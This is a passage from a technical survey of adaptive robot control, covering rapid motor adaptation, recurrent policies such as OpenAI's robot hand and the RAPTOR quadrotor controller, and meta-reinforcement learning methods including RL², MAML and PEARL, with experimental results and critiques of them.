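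We would expect this persistence if the module were estimating θ. If it had responded only to the disturbance in the robot's state, its output should have returned to normal along with the gait. The traces don't establish that the new estimate caused the recovery. Testing that would require a run with the estimate held at its old value. Qi and colleagues did something similar with the simulated hand. They froze the estimate after the first time step, and the rotation score fell from 222 to 91. But an estimate made that early rests on almost no evidence, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lack of updating and how much from a poor estimate.

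### When the history is not enough

RMA trains its base policy with exact extrinsics and then runs it on estimates. This reduced the quadruped's performance only slightly, but a two-legged robot has less margin for error. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) compressed 147 environment numbers into eight extrinsics for Cassie, a life-sized biped, and estimated these from about two seconds of history. The estimation error stayed high throughout training, which they attribute to extrinsics that the joint readings don't fully reveal.

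A-RMA addresses this problem by adding a third training phase, which freezes the adaptation module and retrains the base policy by reinforcement learning on the module's estimates. Suppose again that the floor might be icy or dry, and the module estimates friction halfway between the two. The original base policy walks as if friction were moderate. During retraining, the policy can learn that this estimate often means ice and that it should step carefully.

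In ten simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds, plain RMA stayed upright for an average of 11.4 seconds and A-RMA for 14.0, close to the 14.2 that A-RMA reached with privileged information. With the estimate frozen at the first step, the average was 7.1 seconds. Both RMA and A-RMA stayed upright at a friction of 0.2, while a robust policy and a conventional controller needed at least 0.3, the lowest value in training. The real robot towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg and crossed foam and loose planks, but each of these tests had only two runs.

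The third phase, in A-RMA, can also teach the policy to probe, or act to gather information, because reward now depends on the quality of the estimates and probing can increase reward. The first phase never teaches this, since a base policy with the true extrinsics gains nothing from probing. Walking provides evidence anyway because every step loads the joints, but the scalar system at rest provides none until the policy pushes.

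*RAIL* (2026) gives a condition under which a student can match its teacher exactly. The teacher must act the same way in all situations that look identical to the student, even if the teacher can tell them apart. Otherwise, no amount of training will let the student copy it.

One response is to train a teacher that the student can imitate. In Fu, Cheng and Pathak's *Deep Whole-Body Control* (2022), the encoder, base policy and module train together with the loss

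L = −J + λ‖z − sg(ẑ)‖ + ‖sg(z) − ẑ‖

J is the expected reward, and sg means that training treats the enclosed term as a constant. The last term trains the module to match the encoder. The middle term pulls the encoder towards codes that the module can estimate, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. RMA is the special case in which λ stays at 0 and the module trains afterwards.

Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadruped with an arm, using payloads of 5 to 6 kg when the training maximum was 3 kg. Survival was 97.4% for the joint method, 95.2% for RMA and 95.8% for the robust policy. Plain RMA therefore had no survival advantage over the robust policy, but it positioned the arm more accurately. The error was 0.26 with RMA and 0.21 with the joint method, against 0.40 with the robust policy, under which the robot mostly stood still. Restricting the teacher lowered the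 expert's survival only slightly, from 98.3% to 97.8%.

Later work has pursued both remedies. Mammadov (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, passes the teacher's and student's observations through a shared encoding to hide from the teacher whatever the student can't observe. *Beyond Robustness* (2025), a study of quadrupeds with shifting loads, retrains the student's estimator and policy with rewards after the teacher-student phase, because small departures from the teacher's actions had made the robots walk worse.

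### Does the policy use the estimate?

An RMA policy that performs about as well as its expert has not necessarily adapted successfully. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), an RMA-style policy for simulated walking with a small humanoid scored 210 with the true extrinsics, 206 with estimates, and 207 with one constant set of extrinsics for every environment. Knowing the true extrinsics barely improved this policy's score, so the estimates could contribute little. The study suggests that a network which receives the extrinsics as a few extra inputs can learn to ignore them.

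A different design, in which the extrinsics rescale and shift the activity of every layer, raised the score to 316 when the policy received the true extrinsics. When an RMA-style module estimated them instead, the score fell to 10, about the level of random actions, probably because this policy was much more sensitive to small errors in its extrinsics. These results come from the study's own version of RMA, which used a window of 15 steps instead of 50.

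Some methods can outperform the expert, which is given the true extrinsics. In *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025), a simulated humanoid copied human movements while its torso mass, centre of mass and joint friction varied. RMA succeeded in 77.8% of trials whether it used true or estimated extrinsics, compared with 73.6% for a policy without history. The paper's new method succeeded in 80.6%. It trains a network to summarize the history in a form that helps a second network predict the robot's next 20 states. Without this prediction task, success fell to 70.4%. Under random pushes, the new method succeeded in 59.0% of trials, compared with 52.2% for RMA with true extrinsics. Learning to predict the robot's motion apparently gave the policy useful information that the encoded parameters lacked.

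RMA policies can still be cautious, as robust policies are. *TAM* (2026) compared an RMA policy with a plain one on pushing objects with a robot arm. The RMA policy had trained with stronger randomization and turned the gripper 250° in total, compared with 334° for the plain policy. The study's own module, which corrects the motor torques after the policy chooses an action, improved both policies but gave the best result with the plain one.

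Researchers also disagree about whether to keep a separate module. Like Kumar and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that a single network mapping history to actions generally did worse. But *DexFormer* (2026) uses one such network to control many different robot hands, and LocoFormer does the same for legged robots, using a much longer history. *CoRMA* (2026) keeps the module for assembly tasks, but has it estimate a short description of the contact between parts, such as whether they are starting to jam, instead of a code for the simulator's parameters.

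Frozen weights may limit recovery. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues added weight updates to a simulated RMA policy. Every 128 steps, their method adjusts the policy towards actions that a second network, frozen after training, scores higher. RMA's adaptation module alone outperformed a version without adaptation, and the weight updates improved performance further across the severities they tested.

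## What do recurrent policies learn while they act?

RMA's adaptation module learns from the correct extrinsics, which the simulator supplies at every step. A recurrent policy, which has memory, can learn to adapt from reward alone when engineers randomize the dynamics during training.

At each step, the network combines its recurrent state h with the new observation o and computes an action from the result:

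h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), a(t) = g(h(t))

In the scalar system, b is either +1 or −1, and runs start from many different positions. The policy can't infer b from a position of 1.1 alone. But if the system was at 1 just before and the policy pushed upwards, b must be +1. Even an untrained recurrent network carries some trace of its earlier inputs, so h differs slightly between b = +1 and b = −1. If a change to the weights of g turns this difference into a push in the right direction, reward goes up and training reinforces the change. Training also adjusts f through backpropagation through time, which calculates how the weights that wrote to memory at one step affected the actions at later steps. The trace of b becomes clearer, even though training includes no labels for b.

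As with RMA's encoder, the network is rewarded only for learning distinctions that matter for choosing actions, so it doesn't need to store accurate physical values. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls this implicit estimation.

Reward is a much weaker training signal than a target. RMA's adaptation module gets a correction for each of its eight outputs at every step, while reward measures only how well a whole sequence of actions worked. OpenAI's recurrent policy for a robot hand trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with 139 days for the base policy of RMA's quadruped, though the hand's task was also much harder.

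### OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained policies for a five-fingered hand with 20 powered joints. The tasks were to turn a block to a series of target orientations and to carry out moves on a Rubik's cube that standard software had worked out. The policies used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of each stored number carries over to the next step. They received the fingertip positions, the object's position and orientation, and the goal, but never the physical parameters.

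Engineers usually choose randomization ranges by hand. Akkaya and colleagues instead used automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts with every parameter fixed at a single value and widens the ranges as the policy improves. In half of the simulated trials, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to the top or bottom of its current range and draws the others from within theirs. After 240 such trials at one end of a range, it averages the number of goals reached. If the average is 20 or more, that end moves outwards by a small step, and if it is 10 or less, the end moves inwards. For the size of the cube, one step is about 0.3%.

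ADR was based on the idea that a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for every possible environment, so if the randomization ranges are wide enough, adjusting during the trial should work better.

On the block task, a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 goals. Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on the real hand and 500 in simulation, where they tested every policy on the manual ranges.

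| Policy | Training time | Mean goals reached, simulation | Mean goals reached, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, partway | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, same time as manual | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer run with more computing | not given | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, longer run with the widest ranges | not given | 46.7 | 32.0 |

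With equal training time, the manual policy did slightly better than the ADR policy in simulation, where it faced the ranges it had trained on, and far worse on the real hand. Manual ranges can work when they fit the hardware. An earlier OpenAI policy had averaged 18.8 on the real hand after months of tuning. When Akkaya and colleagues reran it after changes to the hand and its setup, it averaged 4.0. ADR probably did better largely because its wide ranges still covered the altered hand. The comparison can't show how much memory contributed, because every policy in it was recurrent.

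Policies learned faster when Akkaya and colleagues widened the ranges gradually than when they trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start. Of the fixed ranges, the widest gave the slowest learning.

With a Rubik's cube containing sensors that measured its face angles, the best policy completed a full 43-step scramble in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. It could also make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they didn't measure success rates for these disturbances. Training included none of these, but it did include other persistent disturbances. In each simulated trial, a small network with random weights, fixed for the whole trial, altered the policy's commands and applied forces to the cube, so the policy practised against many odd forces that no physical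 parameter describes.

### Memory wipes and broken joints

The real hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and again after it had been stuck on one rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suggested that the recurrent state held too little information about the cube's dynamics at first, and lost some information later while the cube was barely moving. They didn't measure this on the real hand, but they studied adaptation more systematically in simulation.

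They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times. After the 10th flip and again after the 30th, they disturbed the trial in one of three ways:

- They wiped the policy's memory by resetting its recurrent state, and left the dynamics alone.
- They redrew all the randomized parameters, and left the memory and the position of the cube alone.
- They broke a randomly chosen joint by preventing it from moving.

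In undisturbed trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and the time per flip gradually fell to about 4 seconds. Failures were also most likely during the first few flips.

The average flip time can fall even if the policy doesn't adapt. Suppose flips always take 4 seconds in half of the simulated worlds and 8 seconds in the other half, which are harder. The average starts at 6 seconds. If the hand soon drops the cube in all the hard worlds, the average falls to 4, though no single trial has become faster. To rule this out, Akkaya and colleagues calculated the times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, so that the same trials contributed to every average. The times therefore describe only successful recoveries, and trials in which the hand never recovered appear only in the failure rates.

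After a memory wipe, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. The weights and dynamics had not changed, so the lost speed must have depended on what was in memory. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of the trial, because the cube began each trial in a random position but sat well in the hand after ten flips. Some of the initial 1.6-second improvement therefore came from the cube's better position, so the wipe gives a fairer measure of what memory contributed.

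Even that measure reflects more than the policy's knowledge of the dynamics. The policy's inputs don't include velocities, so it has to infer them from successive positions, and wiping its memory erases those estimates too. At 12.5 steps a second, the network could rebuild them in a fraction of a second, so losing them would explain only a short delay.

Redrawing the dynamics also slowed the hand for a while, but it caused more failures than wiping the memory, after which the failure rate stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy kept taking actions suited to the old dynamics. The scalar system has the same problem, since it only probes gently when its memory is empty but pushes at full strength in the wrong direction when its memory holds the wrong sign.

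Survivorship may also explain part of this difference, because the failure rates have to include the trials that ended early. By the tenth flip, many trials with difficult dynamics would already have failed, so those still running had easier dynamics than average. Wiping memory left these easier dynamics in place, whereas redrawing the dynamics brought difficult ones back. Failures would then rise, and fall again as the difficult trials dropped out, even if the policy couldn't adapt at all. Wiping the memory at the redraw could separate the two explanations, since it should prevent some of the failures if outdated memory was causing them.

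When a joint broke partway through a trial, the failure rate jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never quite caught up with that of trials in which a joint was broken from the beginning. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy may have locked information about the intact hand into its recurrent state and become less able to adjust, or that it may have had less time to learn about the broken joint, since the policy in the other trials had at least ten more flips to do so. Comparing the two groups at the same number of flips after the break would help to decide between these explanations. The second disturbance, after the 30th flip, also complicates the comparison, because if the first joint stayed broken when another failed, the hand then had two broken joints while the comparison hand had one.

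Even with a joint broken from the start, the policy improved over all 50 flips but never matched its performance with an intact hand. The gap may come from the hand rather than the policy, since a dead joint might slow the hand under any controller. The same experiments with rotations of the cube's faces gave comparable results.

### Reading the recurrent state

These experiments show that memory affects behaviour, but not what the memory contains. Researchers can investigate its contents with a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict from the LSTM's state whether a physical parameter was above or below the middle of its range. They tested it on newly drawn worlds, where guessing would be right about half the time.

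At the first step of a trial, the probes did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80% for the cube's size but only to 50–60% for its mass. A finer probe sorted cube size into eight bins, each about 2 mm wide. Its uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, then levelled off at about 2 bits, which is equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely sizes down to four.

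Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy stores only the information it needs. The cube's size affects how the fingers must move, while a somewhat heavier cube may need much the same grip. As evidence, they note that the block policy's state contained more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy's. The block policy tossed the block to turn it, so mass mattered more for its actions.

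A low score can also mean that the motion provided little evidence. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a finger pushes an object with hidden mass, drag and stiffness. The object's motion reveals its drag when it glides freely and its mass when something strikes it. In recordings dominated by contact, drag was hard to estimate even from the object's exact position and velocity. Likewise, tossing a block may reveal its mass better than carefully turning a cube in the palm, so the difference between OpenAI's two policies doesn't show which explanation is right.

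A high score is also ambiguous, because the recurrent state reflects the current observation as well as the history. Fingers are further apart when holding a large cube than a small one, so a probe might predict the size from the current grip, without memory. The low accuracy at the first step doesn't rule this out, since the fingers may not yet have closed around the cube. Training the same probe on the current observation alone would show how much the history added.

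The probes were also more accurate on policies with wider training ranges. For block policies at four stages of ADR, their accuracy in predicting block size after 4.8 seconds was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%. This fits the idea that more varied training encourages policies to identify the dynamics they face, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

### RAPTOR: one policy for many quadrotors

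Training a recurrent policy on reward alone doesn't always work. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, first tried it on quadrotors, aircraft with four propellers, and saw no sign of convergence. They then divided the work between many specialist teachers, which learned by reinforcement learning, and a single recurrent student, which learned by imitation. The procedure, which they call meta-imitation learning, has four steps:

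1. Generate 1,000 simulated quadrotors, with masses from 20 g to 5 kg and a maximum thrust of 1.5 to 5 times their weight. Choose their other properties, such as arm length and inertia, to be physically consistent with these.
2. Train a separate teacher to fly each quadrotor. The teachers need no memory, because each flies only one machine. They also observe the motor speeds and any outside force on the aircraft, which the student can't.
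3. For ten rounds, let the teachers fly and train the student to predict their motor commands from the history.
4. For the remaining 990 rounds, let the student fly every quadrotor ten times per round. At each moment, the matching teacher supplies the command it would have given, and the student trains on the difference.

The quantity that training reduces is the squared difference between the two commands:

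‖π*(s(t); θ) − π(o(0), a(0), …, o(t))‖²

Here π* is the teacher for the quadrotor with parameters θ, and π is the student. The student's input includes neither θ nor the identity of the teacher correcting it. The same observation can require a strong command on one quadrotor and a weak one on another, so the student can match its teachers only by using the history.

As with RMA's module, squared error favours an average, in this case the average of the commands from all the teachers whose quadrotors fit the history. Imitation also doesn't reward the student for probing, but flight provides evidence anyway because a quadrotor must constantly produce thrust to stay in the air.

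The teachers took about 34 hours to train on one laptop, and the student took another two. The student has 2,084 parameters and a recurrent state of 16 numbers, whereas OpenAI's policy for the hand had 13.9 million parameters. The student needs less than a tenth of the computing power available on even the smallest quadrotors.

Eschmann and colleagues flew this one frozen network on ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. In a figure-eight test with a 5.5-second loop, the typical position error ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 m. On a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie, the error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained only for that aircraft. The network trained on five-second flights, but it flew for minutes at a time, until the batteries ran out.

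They also tested it in more unusual conditions:

- They switched it on in mid-air, with an empty memory, while the aircraft was moving at 4.5 m/s, and it brought the aircraft under control.
- They hit a hovering quadrotor from below so hard that it tilted more than 90°. It lost height but recovered.
- They replaced one, two and then three of the two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The quadrotor stayed stable and could still follow a path, although all four propellers had been identical on every aircraft in training.
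- They loaded a quadrotor with 1.2 kg of water bottles, which brought it to 2.4 kg. It could still hover.

These disturbance tests were demonstrations without success rates, and they did not include a memoryless policy trained on the same 1,000 quadrotors. Such a policy might have kept a quadrotor flying in some of the tests. Eschmann and colleagues mention that another group's memoryless racing policy flew two quadrotors, with maximum thrusts of about 5.8 and 11 times their weight.

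Other groups have since started using RAPTOR. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) describes a drone that follows spoken or written directions and uses RAPTOR, without retraining, to turn its planned path into motor commands. PX4, an open-source autopilot, now includes RAPTOR as an experimental module. PX4's *RAPTOR* documentation page reports speeds above 17 m/s outdoors and no crashes, but advises users to start with a switch that returns control to the pilot when released.

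### What RAPTOR's memory encodes

When Eschmann and colleagues rested a tool on top of a hovering quadrotor, the aircraft returned to its target height. A policy that responded only to position, orientation and velocity would have settled lower, because at the target height it would give the same command as before, which would now be too weak. A policy with memory can correct this without estimating the new weight. Like Nussbaum's controller, conventional flight controllers recover without identifying the dynamics. They add up the height error over time and increase the thrust until the error is gone.

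To test whether RAPTOR identifies properties of the aircraft it is flying, Eschmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the thrust-to-weight ratio (maximum thrust divided by weight) from the 16 numbers in the policy's recurrent state. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, so it can succeed only if the information is stored in a simple form. On test data from new flights, the probe explained 95% of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale from 1.5 to 5. In one simulated recovery that began with the aircraft pitched back by 90°, the estimate quickly became roughly correct and then improved.

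However, a controller that only adds up errors could produce a similar reading of the thrust-to-weight ratio. A quadrotor that can lift four times its weight hovers at a quarter of its maximum thrust, and one that can lift twice its weight hovers at half. Once the controller has settled, the ratio can therefore be calculated from its stored command. RAPTOR also receives its previous motor command as an input, which makes this command easy to store. The reading during the recovery is better evidence of identification, because the aircraft hadn't yet settled into a hover.

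Some of the real quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suspect that the policy estimates the aircraft's properties by comparing changes in velocity with its recent motor commands, and that a delay disrupts the comparison. The bobbing would fit a policy that identifies these properties as it flies, but delays can make almost any feedback controller oscillate.

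A sudden change of target can also look like a change in dynamics. The policy receives the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target, so when the target's velocity jumps, the aircraft seems to have accelerated impossibly fast. A network with memory could infer from this that the motors are very powerful or that gravity is different. Eschmann and colleagues therefore used moving targets in half of the training flights. A memoryless policy wouldn't need this training, because it infers nothing from the sequence of observations.

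### Limits of recurrent adaptation

RAPTOR's performance declined outside its training range. On a simulated quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, more than twice the training maximum, it stayed in control and could follow fast paths, but with a large height error. When Eschmann and colleagues capped the ratio at 5, tracking became excellent again.

*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes RAPTOR for computationally heavy and complex training and for not explicitly estimating outside forces. The complaint about complexity seems fairer than the one about computation, since RAPTOR's whole training procedure takes a day and a half on a laptop. *MAVEN* (2026) instead trains a single adaptive policy by meta-reinforcement learning. A real quadrotor using this policy flew the same course three times without landing, while researchers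 attached magnets between runs to raise its mass from 330 g to 550 g.

RAPTOR also covers only one body plan, with four upright motors in a symmetric X. Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, tried a much wider variety, including aircraft with tilted and unevenly placed motors. They trained two recurrent policies on the same random designs. One received a description of how each motor accelerates the body, and the other relied on its memory instead. On 1,024 test designs with six motors, the policy given the description completed the course without crashing on 85%, and the policy without it on 38%. With four motors, the figures were 80% and 58%.

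They conclude that recurrence alone isn't enough to infer such varied bodies. The task does seem harder than RAPTOR's, for a reason the scalar system illustrates. RAPTOR's quadrotors differ mainly in how strongly and quickly they respond to a command, while these aircraft also differ in the direction each motor pushes them. A policy that has to learn those directions in flight may crash before it has enough evidence.

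But the result may also reflect how the policies were trained. Both learned directly from reward, the approach that had failed for RAPTOR, and each trained for only five minutes. When Konstantaropoulos and colleagues gave the informed policy mass and inertia as separate inputs, instead of already combined with the motor layout, its success rate fell from 85% to 67%, although the inputs contained the same information. If five minutes wasn't enough for a policy to learn to fully use information it was given, it probably wasn't enough to learn to infer that information from flight either.

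## How does meta-reinforcement learning train a policy to adapt?

OpenAI trained its robot hand's policy to maximize reward within a single trial, and the policy began each trial with an empty memory. Meta-reinforcement learning usually lets a policy keep its memory through several trials of the same task and trains it on the total reward. A fall in the first trial can then be worthwhile if it helps the policy prevent falls in the next four. The "meta" refers to learning at two speeds. Training slowly changes the network's weights across many tasks, while the trained network quickly updates its memory within one task.

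### Two loops

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed almost the same design in the same month. RL² trains a recurrent network as follows:

1. Draw a task at random, with its own hidden parameters θ, and clear the recurrent state.
2. Let the policy attempt the task n times. Each attempt starts from a reset, but the recurrent state carries over. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an attempt.
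3. After many such series, adjust the weights by ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the total reward per series.

Each attempt is a trial and each series is an episode, although Duan and colleagues use the two words the other way round. The quantity that training increases is

J(w) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ r(k, t) ]

where r(k, t) is the reward at step t of trial k, and k runs from 1 to n. The expectation covers the choice of task as well as chance events within it. (Duan and colleagues also give later rewards slightly less weight.)

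The objective J encourages exploration without an explicit term for it. The policy's actions in the first trial affect what it remembers in the second, so reward in the second trial reinforces useful experiments in the first. If training optimized each trial's reward separately, this incentive would disappear. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore early as implicit in the objective.

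Duan and colleagues tested RL² in simulated mazes, where the policy received only the view from its current position. It earned one point for reaching a hidden target and lost 0.04 points per step. The policy trained with two trials in each maze. In 1,000 new mazes, successful first trials took 52 steps on average and successful second trials took 39, although the policy sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Given five trials, it still found the target almost every time, but trials three to five, which training had not included, were slightly slower than the second.

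### When is a test worth its cost?

How much a policy should explore depends on what it already knows and how much time is left. The theory of Bayes-adaptive decision problems makes this exact by adding a belief state β, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. Suppose action a leads from state s to s′ with reward r. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

β′(θ) ∝ β(θ) · P(s′, r | s, a, θ)

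For example, if a robot's foot slips on 90% of icy floors and 20% of dry ones, one slip raises the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.82.

The agent faces an ordinary decision problem whose state is the pair (s, β). With N steps left, the highest expected total reward it can achieve is

V(N, s, β) = max over a of E[ r + V(N−1, s′, β′) ]

where the expectation averages over θ according to β. A policy that always takes the maximizing action is called Bayes-optimal. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, put it, such a policy explores only insofar as this increases expected reward within the time available.

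Suppose a floor is either icy or dry, with equal probability, and stays that way for a whole episode. In each trial, the robot can run, walk carefully, or spend the trial testing the floor with one foot. Running or testing reveals whether the floor is icy, but walking carefully does not.

| Choice | Reward on a dry floor | Reward on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −20 |
| Walk carefully | 4 | 4 |
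| Test | −1 | −1 |

A robot that knows whether the floor is dry or icy earns 10 per trial on a dry floor and 4 on an icy one, an average of 7. Over five trials, testing the floor first earns an average of −1 + 4 × 7 = 27, running first earns −5 + 4 × 7 = 23, and walking carefully throughout earns 20. Testing is therefore the best first action, even though the test itself loses reward on either floor. With only two trials, walking carefully is better because it earns 8, while testing first earns an average of 6.

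The best choice also depends on the initial probability of ice. With five trials, the robot should run if this probability is below 0.37, test if it is between 0.37 and 0.79, and walk carefully if it is higher.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on a problem of this kind. The network had five pulls on 11 slot machines, or arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, less than the average of 1.4 for the others. But an agent that pulls it first and then keeps pulling the arm that pays 5 averages 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 over five pulls, while one that tries the other arms in turn until it finds the 5 averages 11.

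The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then stayed with the arm that paid 5. Thompson sampling, a standard method, searched through the other arms instead. It draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as though it were true, so it never pulls the eleventh arm, which isn't the best choice under any single hypothesis.

### Why training favours Bayes-optimal behaviour

Solving the equation for V directly is practical only for the smallest problems, because there are so many possible beliefs. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why training a network with memory can approximate the solution without representing the equation.

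Among training runs that begin with the same history h of observations, actions and rewards, the share that come from task θ is P(θ | h), exactly the probability given by Bayes' rule. The network has received the same inputs in all of these runs up to the end of h, so it has to respond to them in the same way. The response with the highest average reward across these runs is the best response under the Bayesian belief. Training to maximize average reward therefore favours a policy that acts as if it had updated a belief, even though the training procedure never computes one.

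Suppose, for example, that each training sequence consists of tosses of a different coin, whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among sequences with three heads in the first four tosses, the next toss is heads two-thirds of the time. A network trained to predict the next toss will approach the same probability after seeing three heads in four tosses, and it needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far. These counts are called sufficient statistics because they contain everything in the history that matters for the task.

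The result describes the best possible network, and Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds it "very strong". In Duan and colleagues' test with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 and a near-optimal method designed by hand earned 464. The same network matched the hand-designed method when they trained it to copy that method's choices, so it could represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. Longer episodes were also harder in small random worlds where both the dynamics and the rewards were unknown. RL² beat all six hand-designed methods over 10 trials, but over 100 trials it earned 1,914 and the best of them 1,974.

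The argument also does not cover histories that never occur in training, such as those from dynamics outside the training range or from episodes longer than those in training. After such a history, the network's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalize.

A wrong initial belief can keep a policy from adapting, even if the policy has the memory it needs and every possible floor appeared in training. Suppose 90% of the training floors were icy. The Bayes-optimal policy then walks carefully in all five trials. If engineers use it where every floor is dry, it will still walk carefully, and because careful walking reveals nothing about the floor, it will never correct its belief.

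Wang and colleagues found that how well a network handled new problems depended on the problems it was trained on. They trained some networks on pairs of arms whose chances of paying out always added up to one, so a pull on either arm gave information about both. This training made the networks worse on pairs of unrelated arms. Among the linked pairs, networks trained on easy ones, with chances such as 25% and 75%, did well on the hardest, at 40% and 60%, but training on the hardest pairs transferred poorly to the others.

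Maximizing average reward can also produce risky behaviour. If 20% of the training floors are icy, the Bayes-optimal policy runs immediately and falls in one in five episodes. Ortega and colleagues warn that policies trained on expected reward ignore risk and are brittle when the model is wrong. They suggest that an agent trained in an imperfect simulator should explore the real world cautiously.

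Bayes-adaptive problems usually assume that θ stays fixed throughout an episode, but Ortega and colleagues' argument also covers tasks that change partway through, provided that training includes the changes. Wang and colleagues trained a network on two arms whose payout rates changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. A simple learner tracks an arm's value v with the update v ← v + α(r − v), where a larger α gives more weight to recent rewards. The network outperformed this learner with α set to its best fixed value, 0.5. When Wang and colleagues fitted the same formula to the network's choices, the fitted α was higher in the episodes with rapid changes, showing that the network had learned to discard old evidence faster when the task was less stable.

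Engineers can also produce meta-learning without intending to. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with limited memory that trains on one long stream of data. Its memory repeatedly returns to an earlier state, and each stretch between returns resembles a new episode that starts under different conditions. Training on many such stretches can teach the network to adapt to them. They note that what the network learns this way is hard to control, and describe undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

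### Adaptation by gradient steps

Memory is not the only way to learn quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which changes the policy's weights during use. Training looks for initial weights w from which one gradient step, or a few, will produce a good policy for a new task:

minimize over w: Σ L( w − α∇L(w; θ); θ )

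The sum runs over the training tasks, and L is the negative expected reward on task θ. The policy first attempts the task with weights w. The rewards determine a gradient step, and the policy attempts the task again with the new weights. Training then adjusts w to improve the reward from the second attempt. The policy adapts by updating its weights, so this is not in-context adaptation. It is also slow for a robot that has just lost a motor, since the policy has to collect whole trials before its first update.

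Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a model of the dynamics instead of a policy. At every time step, their method GrBAL takes the most recent M steps and makes one gradient update to improve the model's predictions of them:

w′ = w + α∇ (1/M) Σ log p( s(m+1) | s(m), a(m); w )

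A separate planner then uses the updated model to search for a good sequence of actions. The robot takes the first action, the system restores the original weights w, and the process repeats. Because every update starts from w, evidence more than M steps old has no effect. A second version, ReBAL, keeps the weights fixed and uses a recurrent network as the model.

GrBAL was tested on a small six-legged robot. The training data were about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. On these surfaces, adaptation brought no clear benefit. GrBAL followed a set path more accurately than a fixed model in five of twelve comparisons, less accurately in six, and equally well in one. It did much better than the fixed model when the robot lost a leg, crossed a slope, towed a load or received miscalibrated position readings, none of which had occurred in training.

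GrBAL also outperformed a conventionally trained model that took similar gradient steps during use. The meta-trained starting weights therefore contributed to the recovery. However, these tests didn't include a robust policy trained on a wide range of dynamics, so they don't show how much such a policy could have handled without adapting.

In simulation, GrBAL generally did better than ReBAL, both on sudden failures and on conditions outside the training distribution. This is possibly because a gradient step reduces the model's error on recent data whatever caused the error, whereas a recurrent network applies an update rule learned from its training tasks. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, places MAML and RL² on a similar scale, with MAML having more built-in structure and RL² relying more on its training data.

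### Explicit beliefs

RL² lets the network learn what to remember. Two methods from 2019 instead train part of the network to represent a probability distribution over tasks.

*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) presents PEARL, a method that describes a task with a short list of numbers, z. An encoder takes each recorded transition (a state, action, reward and next state) and outputs a bell curve over the possible values of z. The product of these curves is the belief about z, which narrows as evidence accumulates. At the start of a trial, the system draws one value of z from the belief, and the policy uses that value until the trial ends.

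This is a learned form of Thompson sampling and has the same weakness. On the floor that may be icy or dry, Thompson sampling draws "dry" half the time and runs, and otherwise draws "ice" and walks carefully. It acts as if its draw were correct, so it never uses a trial to test the floor. Its average over five trials is about 20.5, compared with 27 for testing first.

PEARL's product of curves also ignores the order of the transitions. This makes training easier, but the encoder can't tell whether evidence came before or after a motor failed. If all transitions are equally informative, 1,000 steps with a working motor will outweigh 100 steps with a dead one. PEARL suits hidden parameters that stay fixed throughout an episode.

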